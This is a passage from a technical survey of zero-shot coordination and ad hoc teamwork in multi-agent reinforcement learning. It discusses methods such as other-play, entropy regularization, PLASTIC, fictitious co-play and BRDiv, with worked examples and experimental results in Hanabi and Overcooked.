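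The objection is correct, but an agreement about training is much easier to make than one about behaviour. Two car makers could settle on a rule once and apply it to junctions neither has thought of. They may not need to match each other's programs closely either. Wolski and colleagues compared 22 versions of other-play that differed in things like the type of network and its starting weights, and the competent ones worked together well. But one team produced all of them by changing details of the same basic algorithm, and programs written by two companies from a written description might differ more. The approach makes sense for designers who can talk to each other beforehand, so it doesn't solve ad hoc teamwork, where they can't.

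### When nobody knows the symmetries

Other-play also needs a list of the task's symmetries, which is easy to write down for Hanabi but much harder for a busy road. Treutlein and colleagues note that finding a task's symmetries is in general as hard as graph isomorphism, the problem of determining whether two networks are identical apart from the names of their nodes. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, avoided needing this list by training a series of agents at the same time, each learning to play with the one a level below.

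If other-play's list of symmetries is incomplete, agents can score much lower with unfamiliar partners. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a version of Overcooked where each cook sees only part of the kitchen. An earlier study had relabelled the ingredients and reported a cross-play score of 47 for other-play. Benintendi and colleagues got 116.8 with the same relabelling after they centred each agent's view on that agent. With the original view, their agents had formed extra conventions based on fixed positions in the kitchen, which relabelling ingredients can't remove.

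One response is to learn the symmetries. *Expected Return Symmetries* describes 11 learned transformations for Hanabi, some of which go beyond relabelling. Applying them to trained policies lowered the average score only from 23.59 to 23.34, so they largely preserved good play. But they are approximate, and the method isn't guaranteed to find every symmetry.

Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, found a way to do without the list. Entropy measures how evenly an agent spreads its choices:

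$$H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a)\log \pi(a)$$

Entropy is zero if an agent always takes the same action and highest if all actions are equally likely. Training programs often add a small bonus for entropy so that agents keep exploring. Forkel and colleagues made the weight of this bonus, $\alpha$, much larger than usual. After training, they had the agents always take their most probable action.

They illustrate the effect with a game in which both players choose one of three actions at the same time:

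| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Action 1** | 2 | -2 | 1 |
| **Action 2** | -2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Action 3** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Agents trained together in self-play settle on action 1 or action 2 and earn 2, but agents from separate runs average 0 when paired. With a partner that acts almost at random, actions 1 and 2 are each worth about $(2 - 2 + 1)/3 = 1/3$, while action 3 is always worth 1, so an agent trained with such a partner learns to prefer action 3. In Forkel and colleagues' experiments, agents switched to action 3 at some value of $\alpha$ between 1.0 and 1.2.

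They proved that for every task, if $\alpha$ is above some threshold, training leads to the same policy from any starting point, and that this policy treats symmetric options alike. The proof assumes an idealised learner that stores a separate value for each situation and follows the exact gradient, the direction of steepest improvement, in infinitely small steps. An earlier version of the paper extended the result to learning in ordinary, noisy steps, but they found a mistake and now present that part as a conjecture.

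In two-player Hanabi, a standard learning algorithm with $\alpha = 0.01$ averaged 24.51 in self-play and 15.45 in cross-play. Raising $\alpha$ to 0.05 left the self-play average almost unchanged at 24.48 but increased the cross-play average to 24.45, above the previous best of 24.30 from a refinement of off-belief learning. With three players, the same change raised the cross-play average from 3.57 to 24.28. Each average comes from only four training runs, but the differences are far too large to be noise. Researchers had treated self-play's failure in Hanabi as a reason to invent specialised algorithms, but much of that failure now seems to have come from one setting. Agents trained with different values of $\alpha$ also played together almost perfectly if the values were high and close to each other, so designers might not have to agree on an exact number.

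High-entropy training fails when a good plan needs a reliable partner. Forkel and colleagues changed Cat and Dog so that Bob also gets 1 for bailing out, and tested penalties of 3 and 8 for removing the barrier. If Bob always guesses, and is right with probability $p$, then with a penalty of 3 Alice does better to remove the barrier than to bail out when $20p - 13 > 1$, or $p > 0.7$. With a penalty of 8, she needs $p > 0.95$. When Bob trains with a large entropy bonus, he makes too many random mistakes to reach 0.95, even when he can see the animal. High-entropy training produced the best safe plan when the penalty was 3, but Alice learned to bail out when it was 8. In Yokai, the game that Wolski and colleagues used, the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only when the agents had become too random to learn the game.

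### Ties that remain

Even an agent that knows every symmetry of a game can face a choice that symmetry doesn't settle. Treutlein and colleagues show this with a game that has two levers and two rounds. The players score 1 for matching and -1 for not matching, and after the first round each sees what the other chose. In the first round they can only choose at random. If they match, two strategies guarantee another match in the second round, since both players can repeat their choice or both can switch.

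After matching in the first round, the players can either both repeat their choices or both switch, and either plan earns 0.5 on average. The first round is worth 0 on average, but half the time the players match and are then certain to score 1 in the second. If they fail to match, both choose at random again, which also averages 0. Other-play rates the two plans equally, so separate runs may learn different ones. If one player repeats and the other switches, they fail in the second round whenever they matched in the first, and average -0.5.

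Treutlein and colleagues resolved such ties by having each designer train up to 32 policies, score them with a neural network whose random weights all designers share, and keep the policy with the highest score. This brought cross-play scores close to the best possible value, but it requires designers to agree on an arbitrary set of numbers. A shared preference for simple plans would be a more natural way to choose repeating over switching. But in a variant where one player has an extra task, other-play makes one player switch after a failed round and the other stay, and there seems to be no good reason to choose either player as the one who switches.

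Researchers suspect that ties of this kind explain part of the roughly eight-point gap between self-play and cross-play that other-play left in Hanabi. The original results fit that idea. Agents with the simplest networks coordinated almost perfectly, and different strategies appeared as the networks became more complex.

High-entropy training doesn't solve the two-round game. If both players choose completely at random, neither gains by doing anything else, so random play is the only policy that training can reach above the threshold. All runs then learn the same policy, but it earns an average of 0.

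### Conventions formed during play

The two-round lever game also shows that some conventions are worth having. Players who match by luck and then repeat their choice have formed a convention using only what both of them saw. Other-play allows this because each agent's relabelling stays the same for the whole game. Off-belief learning can rule it out because, as Hayler and colleagues point out, an agent that treats its partner's past actions as random discards any convention formed during the interaction. They saw similar overcaution in GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast after giving the models a "coordination-friendly definition", their term for written advice against arbitrary conventions.

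*Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) includes a signalling game that shows how many points an agent can miss by ignoring a partner's conventions. In each of 16 rounds, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four signals. Bob either guesses the number, for a reward of 1 or -1, or bails out for 0, and then learns the answer. Suppose Alice always signals, using a private code with a different signal for each number. If Bob was trained with first-level off-belief learning, he gives each guess a one in four chance of being right. A guess is then worth -0.5 on average, so he bails out in all 16 rounds and earns nothing. If Bob instead keeps track of the answers, he can bail out the first time he sees each of three signals, work out the fourth by elimination, and earn at least 13 points. Hu and colleagues acknowledged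 this limitation in their off-belief paper, writing that people commonly adapt to each other and form conventions within a game, and that agents would need fundamentally new methods to do the same.

MATE, a method that Benintendi and colleagues published in October 2026, is one attempt to avoid arbitrary conventions. It is based on joint attention, the human habit of following another person's gaze to the same object. Each agent has an attention map, which records how much weight its neural network gives to each part of the image it sees. At every step, the agent also receives its partner's map from the previous step. Training rewards an agent for attending to the objects that its partner will attend to next. Other-play's relabelling prevents the pair from settling on a particular colour or position.

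MATE was tested in a game where two agents have to pick the same card out of five. The agents have seven steps to prepare, and then each chooses in private. MATE agents from separate runs chose the same card 82% of the time, while agents trained with other-play or high-entropy training stayed at the chance level of 20%. The comparison is a little unfair, since the other methods gave an agent no information about what its partner was doing. But agents that exchanged maps without the training that ties attention to objects also stayed at chance.

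The advantage was smaller in the Overcooked variant, where the cooks often can't see the same things. MATE averaged 132.2 in cross-play and high-entropy training averaged 125.3, but the second figure has a standard error of 14.4, so the two may be equally good. MATE also needs a program that picks out the relevant objects during training, and Benintendi and colleagues haven't tried it with people. A more basic difficulty is that an attention map is internal to a network, unlike a person's gaze, which anyone nearby can see. Designers would have to agree to exchange these maps, and an agent from a laboratory that hadn't agreed might not have any to share.

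## Working out what kind of partner one has

An agent that can't settle conventions in advance can still try to work out its partner's habits by watching. Learning them from nothing usually takes too long, so many agents start with a list of possibilities. Each *teammate type* on the list is a hypothesis about how the partner behaves, written as a policy. Suppose the agent gives type $\theta$ a probability $b(\theta)$, and the partner then takes action $a$ after observing $o$. Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

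$$b'(\theta) = \frac{b(\theta)\,\pi_\theta(a \mid o)}{\sum_{\theta'} b(\theta')\,\pi_{\theta'}(a \mid o)}$$

For example, suppose an agent in Overcooked has a partner that is equally likely to be an "onion cook" or a "dish cook". On each trip, an onion cook fetches an onion with probability 0.8 and a dish with probability 0.2. For a dish cook, the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6. If the partner first fetches an onion, the probability that it is an onion cook rises to

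$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.4} = \frac{2}{3}$$

If it then fetches a dish, the probability falls to 0.4, and another onion brings it back up to 0.57.

The agent now needs the best response to this mixture of types. Suppose the team serves 5 soups if the two cooks fetch different things and 1 if they mostly fetch the same thing. The agent can also ignore its partner and do every job itself, which yields 3.5 soups on average with either type. The table shows the expected number of soups for each plan.

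| Partner's latest trip | Probability of onion cook | Fetch dishes | Fetch onions | Work alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.50 | 3.0 | 3.0 | **3.5** |
| Onion | 0.67 | **3.7** | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| Dish | 0.40 | 2.6 | 3.4 | **3.5** |
| Onion | 0.57 | 3.3 | 2.7 | **3.5** |

After the third trip, the partner is probably an onion cook, but the agent should still work alone. Fetching dishes is the better plan only when that probability is above 0.625.

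### PLASTIC

In *Making Friends on the Fly* (2017), Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues turned this approach into an algorithm called PLASTIC, which has two versions. PLASTIC–Model plans using a model of each type. It simulates many possible futures, drawing a type for each one according to its current beliefs, and takes the action that leads to the best results. PLASTIC–Policy is for tasks too complicated to simulate well. It learns a separate policy for playing with each past team, then follows the policy for the past team that seems most likely to match the new one. In the cooking example, PLASTIC–Policy would fetch dishes after the third trip, because it acts on the most likely type and not on the mixture of types.

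Both versions replace Bayes' rule with a gentler update. Under Bayes' rule, a type that gave zero probability to something the partner did is ruled out forever, even if it was right about everything else. PLASTIC instead multiplies each type's weight by

$$1 - \eta\,\bigl(1 - \pi_\theta(a \mid o)\bigr)$$

and rescales the weights to add up to 1. The setting $\eta$ is at most 0.5, so one bad mistake can't cost a type more than half its weight before rescaling. With $\eta = 0.5$, the probability of an onion cook in the example would go from 0.50 to 0.56, 0.49 and 0.55.

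Barrett and colleagues state that this update still converges to the true type if the set contains it, but it may not when partners act partly at random. Suppose a partner fetches onions on 70% of its trips. A type that describes this exactly has an average loss, $1 - \pi_\theta(a \mid o)$, of $0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.42$. A type that always fetches onions has an average loss of only 0.3, so the update comes to favour the wrong type.

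PLASTIC–Model was tested on a pursuit task in which four predators have to surround a randomly moving prey on a grid whose edges wrap around. The score is the number of captures in 500 steps. On a 20-by-20 grid with one kind of hand-written teammate, the agent averaged 15.07 captures when it had the correct model of its teammates. Another copy of the teammates' program, put in the agent's place for comparison, averaged 6.12.

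A harder test used 29 teams of predators that students had written for a class, without ad hoc teamwork in mind. The agent had only four hand-written types, none of which matched these teams, but it still averaged 13.36 captures to the copy's 9.97. Much of the gain may have come from planning ahead rather than from recognising its teammates, because the four types predicted the students' teams poorly. They scored only 0.098 on Barrett and colleagues' scale, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than assuming all actions are equally likely.

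Types learned from experience predicted the students' teams better, at about 0.3. The agent watched each team for 50,000 steps and learned a model of it. When the researchers left out the current team's model, the agent did somewhat worse, but still better than the copy. The agent could build a useful model of a new team after watching it for only ten steps, if it combined those steps with its records of the other teams.

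The soccer experiments used a shorter game in which attackers try to score in one half of the field. The agent's teammates came from six teams that had competed at RoboCup in 2013, plus the public code that many teams build on. PLASTIC–Policy first learned from 100,000 games with each of the seven. It then joined one of them without being told which, and after five games its top guess was correct 90% of the time. In the version with two attackers and two defenders, it soon did about as well as an agent that knew the team from the start. An agent that chose among the same seven policies by trial and error needed about 10,000 games to reach a scoring rate of 41.8%. A single policy trained on all seven teams scored in 38.2% of games, so recognising the team raised the scoring rate by only a few percentage points.

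The agent had practised with all seven of these teams, although Barrett and colleagues describe them as previously unknown. The soccer experiment therefore tested whether the agent could recognise a familiar team, and only the pursuit experiments included partners it had not practised with.

### A partner outside the set

The students' teams were fairly mild examples of unfamiliar partners, since they were all trying to catch the same prey as fast as possible. A type-based agent has more difficulty when no type on its list even roughly matches its partner. Its probabilities always add up to 1, so it can become nearly certain of a type just because the others predict even worse.

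In the cooking example, ten onions in a row make the odds 1,024 to 1 in favour of an onion cook, even if the partner leaves every onion on a counter and never fills the pot. The agent will then wait with a dish for soup that isn't being made. Bayes' rule compares the types with each other but doesn't check whether any of them is correct. A designer could add such a check and have the agent work alone if even the best-fitting type predicts badly. But the check would detect the problem with this partner only if the types also predicted what it does with the onions.

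### Learned types and partners that change

An agent can find partner types in recordings of play, without a designer specifying them or a separate model of each past partner. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) describes an agent called TALENTS that does this. One neural network compresses a stretch of a player's behaviour into a short list of numbers, and another predicts the player's next actions from that list. Players with similar habits tend to get similar numbers, so a clustering algorithm can group them into types. The agent then learns how to respond to each type.

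TALENTS also allows for partners that change strategy partway through a game. After each update, it takes a small fraction $\alpha$ of every type's weight and shares it equally among all $K$ types:

$$b(\theta) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,b(\theta) + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

This keeps any type's probability from falling so low that it takes a long time to recover. After ten onions in a row, an agent using Bayes' rule would need to see seven dishes in a row to consider a dish cook more likely. With sharing at $\alpha = 0.1$, it would need only two. When a different partner took over halfway through a game, a version of TALENTS without this step failed to adjust and scored less in the second half. In a study with 119 people, TALENTS had higher team scores than two agents that did not infer types.

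The paper also offers a guarantee that with a new partner, the agent will do no worse than the best response to the closest type from training. However, the bound behind it covers errors in predicting the partner's actions, not lost reward. The cook who hoards onions, for example, is easy to predict, but an agent that relies on that cook will score badly. The paper acknowledges that TALENTS can only generalise to partners that behave like those in its training data. TALENTS also did badly in Forced Coordination, where its best average was 56.6, while an agent that trained with the same partners but did not use types averaged 78.5.

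### Several agents among strangers

In larger teams, an agent may have to identify several teammates at once, who may join or leave during the task. *A Survey of Progress on Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Environment* (2023) describes two methods for such problems. GPL handles changes in the number and types of teammates with a graph neural network, which can take in a varying number of agents. ODITS uses the agent's own partial view to infer how teammates behave.

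One designer may also control several members of the team. Wang and colleagues call this N-agent ad hoc teamwork, and give the example of a warehouse where robots from two companies have to lift a box together. They show with a small game that copying one good ad hoc agent isn't enough. Three players each choose 0 or 1, and the team wins if exactly one chooses 1. Strangers choose 1 with probability 1/3.

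If a designer controls one player, which chooses 1 with probability $p$, the team wins with probability

$$p\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^2 + (1-p)\cdot 2\cdot\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{2}{3} = \tfrac{4}{9}$$

The result is the same for every $p$, so training could produce any of them. But if the designer controls two players that both use this policy independently, the probability of winning becomes

$$\frac{(1-p)(1+3p)}{3}$$

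Two copies of the same agent win at most 4/9 of the time, when each chooses 1 with probability $p = 1/3$. If training produced an agent that always chooses 1, which is a good choice for a single agent, two copies of it would never win. Two agents that train together can split the roles, with one always choosing 0 and the other always choosing 1. They then win whenever the stranger chooses 0, which is two thirds of the time.

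Wang and colleagues' method, POAM, trains the controlled agents together with varying numbers of unfamiliar teammates. Each agent condenses what it has seen into a list of numbers describing the team, much as TALENTS does for one partner, and uses that list to choose its actions. POAM was tested on a pursuit task and four battles from the video game StarCraft II. It had the best final results in three of the five tasks, and a version without the team description did about as well in the other two. Both versions did worse with teams they had not trained with, although POAM kept an advantage.

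The controlled agents in these tests were identical and could not communicate. The tests also cover only a limited kind of change in membership. *Shapley Machine* (2025) points out that the total team size is fixed, so each additional controlled agent means one fewer stranger.

### Adapting to a partner and influencing it

Besides discovering how its partner acts, an agent may be able to change what the partner does. Barrett and colleagues measured how much teammates' next moves depended on the agent's current move, on a scale from 0 to 1. They found a dependence of about 0.8 for the students' predators and 0.26 for soccer with a single teammate. But none of these teammates learned from the agent over time, and PLASTIC assumes that they don't.

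A partner that adapts can mislead an agent that only looks for fixed habits. Suppose two players choose between two levers in every round. They earn 2 if both pull lever A, 1 if both pull lever B and nothing if they pull different ones. Both pull B in the first round, and from then on the partner copies whatever the agent pulled in the previous round. If the agent considers only two types of partner, "always pulls A" and "always pulls B", it will conclude that the partner always pulls B and pull B itself. The partner copies it, so every round seems to confirm the wrong type and the pair earns 1 per round indefinitely.

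If the agent's set of types includes "copies my last pull", it can do better by switching to A. Switching earns nothing in the first round and 2 in every later one, so over $n$ rounds the agent gets $2(n-1)$ instead of $n$, which is more if at least three rounds remain. The agent is still choosing a best response, but to a policy that includes the partner's reactions. Whether a best response counts as adapting or influencing therefore depends on what the types describe.

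Such types are much harder to write for a partner that learns, because its behaviour can depend on everything that has happened and on its own guesses about the agent. Two agents can also fail to coordinate because both are adapting. If each copies the other's last pull and they start on different levers, they will swap levers every round and never match.

### Adapting without further training

In a recent approach called *in-context reinforcement learning*, a neural network chooses each action from a record of its recent observations, actions and rewards. Its internal settings stay fixed during the game, so it can adapt only by using this record. This has worked in some single-agent tasks. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a test called ICRL4AHT to see whether it also works with unfamiliar partners.

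The experiments used a version of Overcooked where each cook sees only part of the kitchen and the recipe changes after each delivery. The networks learned from about 150 million steps of play with 80 partners trained by reinforcement learning. One method, algorithm distillation, trains a network to imitate another agent's learning, from random play to expert play. The other, a decision-pretrained transformer, learns to predict what an expert would do. The test partners were hand-written programs of four kinds, from cooks that do little without help to cooks that can do nearly everything themselves. Each partner stayed the same for 100 rounds.

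The networks showed almost no sign of adapting, and their scores were generally no higher in late rounds than in early ones. With new partners in familiar kitchens, the two methods averaged 8.1 and 7.4, and an agent acting at random also averaged 7.4. In new kitchens, the two methods averaged 2.6 and 6.9, below the random agent's 8.0. Neither showing the networks their partner's actions nor giving them longer records reliably helped, and larger networks brought only modest gains.

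These were fairly small networks trained from scratch on this game, so the result is weak evidence about large language models. The scores also depended heavily on the partner. In four of the six familiar kitchens, both methods averaged 40 with the most capable partners and 0 with the two least capable kinds, and the random agent did almost as well. Jing and colleagues conclude that the networks failed to infer the partner's policy. But an agent would produce the same scores if it recognised its partner but had never learned a suitable response.

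Wallace, Siddique and Cao (2025), in *RECOLLAB*, separated these two steps. They trained five types of Overcooked partner by giving extra rewards for jobs such as filling pots or picking up plates. They also trained a best response to each type. The agent plays the first 20 of 400 steps with a default policy. GPT-5 then classifies the partner from a written summary of its behavior, and the agent switches to the matching response. In the full version, called ReCoLLAB, GPT-5 also receives the five most similar examples from earlier games. The table gives the share of partners each method identified correctly and the average reward.

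| Method | Cramped Room | Asymmetric Advantages | Coordination Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without examples | 66%, 103.2 | 39%, 149.6 | 35%, 66.4 |
| GPT-5 with examples | 92%, 120.8 | 77%, 181.6 | 96%, 146.4 |
| PLASTIC | 81%, 119.2 | 69%, 200.8 | 58%, 133.6 |
| Logistic regression | 96%, 129.6 | 69%, 200.8 | 81%, 140.0 |
| Correct type from the start | 188.0 | 272.0 | 188.0 |

GPT-5 did well only when it was given the examples, and even then it was not clearly better than logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier that used the same kind of summary. The averages come from only five runs, and the differences in reward between the two methods are small compared with the variation between runs. Every partner belonged to one of the five known types, so the experiment did not test whether a language model's general knowledge helps with a partner outside that set.

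Identifying the partner correctly also didn't guarantee a high reward. In Cramped Room, an agent using logistic regression identified its partner correctly 96% of the time but earned only 69% as much as an agent given the correct type from the start. The 20 steps of watching take up just 5% of the game, so lost time can't explain most of the gap. The default policy may leave the cooks in a situation that the new policy handles badly. Wallace and colleagues found signs of this in Coordination Ring, where watching for longer than 20 steps reduced the reward, and they suggest that poor cooperation can be hard to escape.

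A language model can also predict a partner's actions directly, without a list of partner types. DTPAgent, which Jing, Li and colleagues presented in *Towards Foresighted AI Cooperators with LLM-driven Decision-Time Planning* (2026), uses two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. One is given examples of the partner's past actions and predicts the partner's next action. The other predicts how the kitchen will change and what reward the team will get. Before each move, the agent uses both copies to simulate ten futures for every action it could take, choosing its own later actions at random. It picks the action that led to the highest reward in any simulation.

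The model predicted the partner's action correctly between 50% and 62% of the time, depending on the kitchen, compared with about 17% for random guessing. The partners in this test were programs that imitate human players. With these partners, DTPAgent generally scored higher than agents trained specifically for Overcooked and three other ways of using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to choose actions. Replacing the partner predictions with random ones lowered its scores substantially. This is better evidence than the pursuit results that knowing the partner matters, because planning alone might explain the gain in pursuit. Four other models (InternLM2.5-7B, GLM-4-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B) gave broadly similar scores.

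More simulations generally raised DTPAgent's scores, but they take a lot of compute because every simulated step needs two predictions from a language model. Judging an action by its best simulation is also risky. In Overcooked a failed plan mostly wastes time, but in Cat and Dog, a light signal that the partner misreads half the time would be valued as a guaranteed 10 points if even one simulation went well.

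## Training with many different partners

An agent can only learn to recognise different habits if it trains with partners that have them. Designers rarely have recordings of the strangers their agent will work with, so they train artificial partners and hope these are similar enough. Much of this work goes back to Carroll and colleagues, who tested how well agents trained by self-play in Overcooked cooperate with people.

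The researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen, split the recordings into two halves, and trained a neural network on each half to imitate human play. One imitator served as a training partner, and the other stood in for people during tests. Self-play agents did very well with their own copies but far worse with the stand-in, and they struggled to match the first imitator's score with it. An agent trained with the first imitator did much better with the stand-in.

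Sixty people then played in all five kitchens, each with one kind of agent. In three kitchens, the agent trained with the imitator earned more than the agents trained without human data, and in the other two it earned about as much as the best of them. Its overall advantage over plain self-play was statistically significant (p = 0.01) when Carroll and colleagues left out games in which people ignored the task and mostly watched the agent or got in its way. With those games included, the advantage fell just short of significance (p = 0.06).

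The self-play agents failed because they were inflexible. Asymmetric Advantages has two pots, but the agents used only one, and waited there for soup while the person filled the other. Coordination Ring is a loop, and the agents expected both cooks to go the same way round for any given part of the task. When a person came from the other direction, the agents kept bumping into them until the person gave way.

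### Fictitious co-play

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, found a way to train more flexible agents without recording anyone. Their method, fictitious co-play, starts with 32 separate self-play runs that differ only in their random seed, so each run can settle on its own conventions. The researchers save three versions of the agent from each run: the untrained network, a half-trained version that earns about half the final reward, and the finished agent. They then train a new agent with partners drawn at random from these 96. It learns to maximise its average return:

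$$\frac{1}{96}\sum_{i=1}^{32}\sum_{c=1}^{3} J(\pi, \pi_{i,c})$$

Here $\pi_{i,c}$ is version $c$ from run $i$. The 96 partners no longer learn, so the new agent has to do all the adapting.

The table gives the average number of soups that an agent and a held-out partner delivered in 540 steps. In the last column, the pool contained only fully trained agents, but they had four different network designs.

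| Test partner | All three versions | Finished agents only | Finished agents, varied networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator of people | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Self-play agents of mixed skill | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

The less skilled partners made the biggest difference. An agent trained with all three versions from only four runs delivered 8.4 soups with the imitator, compared with 4.7 for an agent trained with 32 finished partners. This suggests that the benefit comes more from learning to cope with a partner that does little or gets in the way than from seeing 32 sets of conventions. The agent delivered 8.6 soups even with an untrained partner, so it had probably learned to do most of the work itself where the kitchen allowed it, which is useful but not quite the same as learning to cooperate.

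In a study with 114 people, who each played 20 one-minute games, pairs that included the fictitious co-play agent delivered significantly more soups than pairs with any other agent, including a self-play agent and one trained with an imitator of people. Participants also preferred the fictitious co-play agent, though only narrowly over the one trained with the imitator (p = 0.047). It used both pots about equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one. The imitator was trained on half of just five recorded games per kitchen, so the study doesn't show that human data is useless.

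### What counts as a different partner

Separate self-play runs may produce similar partners, so later methods try to make the partners different. According to Ni and colleagues, one popular method rewards a group of partners for high entropy in their average policy, meaning that the group spreads its actions widely. But partners that act differently can still require the same response from the agent.

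Suppose two cooks make two laps of a ring-shaped kitchen. They score 1 point for each lap if they go the same way round, and nothing if they go opposite ways and block each other. One training partner always goes clockwise, and another does the same but turns on the spot before each delivery. The best response to both is to go clockwise. An agent trained with these two partners scores the full 2 points by always going clockwise, so it never needs to observe its partner. If it then meets a cook who goes anticlockwise, it scores 0.

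If we replace the partner that turns on the spot with one that always goes anticlockwise, an agent with a fixed direction earns 2 with one partner and 0 with the other, for an average of 1. An agent that guesses on the first lap and copies its partner on the second averages 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. Watching the partner now earns more, so training can teach the agent to do it.

BRDiv, a method from *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity* (2022), looks for this kind of difference. It trains a set of partners together with a best response to each one. In the version that Jing and colleagues used to produce training partners for their benchmark, partner $k$ learns to maximise

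$$2\,J(\pi_k, \pi_k) - \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j \neq k} J(\pi_k, BR_j)$$

where $BR_j$ is the best response to partner $j$. In the ring kitchen, a clockwise partner paired in the pool with the one that turns on the spot gets $2 \times 2 - 0.5 \times 2 = 3$. If the other partner in the pool goes anticlockwise, it gets $2 \times 2 - 0 = 4$. The objective therefore favours the pool that teaches the agent to watch.

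This objective has a loophole. A partner could turn on the spot at the start and then move only if the other cook also turned. It would earn 2 with its own copy and 0 with everyone else, which is a perfect result for BRDiv, but the agent would learn only a signal that no stranger uses. CoMeDi, a method from *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), is meant to close the loophole by also training partners to cooperate from situations that mismatched pairs get into. In its Overcooked study, people averaged 3.25 with an expert human partner. Of the agents tested, including one whose training partners simply minimised cross-play scores, only CoMeDi beat that average (p = 0.045). People also followed several conventions, and the one that ordinary self-play finds worked well in only half of the situations where the choice mattered.

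A larger pool doesn't always produce a more adaptive agent. Ni and colleagues tested this in their signalling game, where each Alice has a private code for four numbers. With a small pool of Alices, a single Bob trained on all of them did about as well as a system that chose among specialised Bobs. With a larger pool, the single Bob did worse, because it settled on one fixed policy that was tolerable with everyone. More partners did help in Strouse and colleagues' kitchens, where deliveries with the imitator rose from 8.4 with four runs to 10.6 with 32, then levelled off. The results probably differ because a compromise works quite well in a kitchen, where a cook can always do something useful, but no single reading of a signal suits two different codes.

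Ni and colleagues avoid the compromise by grouping the partners and training a specialist for each group. They measure how similar two pairs of agents, $A$ and $B$, are by dividing the pairs' cross-play scores by their self-play scores:

$$s(A,B) = \frac{2\,XP(A,B)}{J(A) + J(B)}$$

Here $XP(A,B)$ is the average score when the two pairs swap partners, and $J(A)$ and $J(B)$ are their self-play scores. In the ring kitchen, two clockwise pairs have a similarity of 1, whatever their other habits, and a clockwise pair and an anticlockwise pair have a similarity of 0.

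### Partners, states or kitchens

Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation for their results: their imitator behaved more randomly than a self-play agent, so it may have helped by exposing the new agent to a wider range of situations rather than by resembling a person. They thought this unlikely, but suggested that an agent trained in many kitchens might learn more general habits even in self-play. Researchers have since tested both ideas and disagree about what training most needs to vary.

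*OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis et al., 2025) argues that most failures in Overcooked come from unfamiliar states. It illustrates this with a variant of Cat and Dog. Alice sees the animal and presses one of several buttons, which lights a numbered bulb on Bob's side. The number is always odd for one animal and even for the other, so Bob can work out which animal it is without any convention. But Bobs trained by self-play failed with unfamiliar Alices because they had seen only the bulbs their own Alice used. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random was right with every partner. In the original Cat and Dog, training with a random partner only teaches Alice to bail out.

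To test this in Overcooked, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents by self-play. At ten points during training, the researchers had every pair play together and saved every tenth state. Each agent then continued in self-play, but started its games from these saved states. No two agents trained together, so they couldn't develop a shared convention. The table compares their average scores with those of ordinary self-play agents.

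| Kitchen | Ordinary: self-play | Ordinary: cross-play | Saved states: self-play | Saved states: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Starting from saved states more than doubled cross-play scores in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, so unfamiliar states clearly explain much of the poor cross-play. But in Coordination Ring the gap between self-play and cross-play fell only from 118 to 71, so Gessler and colleagues overstate the result when they write that this nearly closes the gap in all kitchens. The saved states also came from games between the same ten agents that later met in the test, whereas a designer preparing an agent for strangers can't collect the states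 those strangers will cause.

Gessler and colleagues concluded that the original Overcooked is a poor test of zero-shot coordination. They built OvercookedV2, in which cooks have a limited view and some information is hidden from one of them. Covering more states in training isn't enough in OvercookedV2. In one of its kitchens, *Expected Return Symmetries* found that agents from separate self-play runs were either highly compatible or incompatible, as one would expect if they had learned different conventions. Training with learned symmetries raised the average cross-play score from 6.74 to 15.8.

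A limited view also makes it harder for an agent to respond to a partner, even after training with many partners. Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, trained agents to predict where an unseen partner is and what it will do next. With 12 held-out partners, their method scored an average of 249.0 in an open layout and 125.8 in a ring, compared with 141.6 and 48.3 for fictitious co-play. In a forced-coordination layout, the scores were 25.4 and 21.9, too close to tell the methods apart. Their method also generates more varied training partners, so these predictions may account for only part of the gain.

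Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, vary the kitchen instead of the partner. Their agent trains only with copies of itself, but it keeps getting new kitchens from a generator that can produce about $10^{17}$ solvable ones. They reason that an agent in a single kitchen can memorise a routine such as "go to the third cell from the left and interact". If the kitchen keeps changing, they argue, the agent has to learn what the task requires, and agents from separate training runs are more likely to learn that in the same way.

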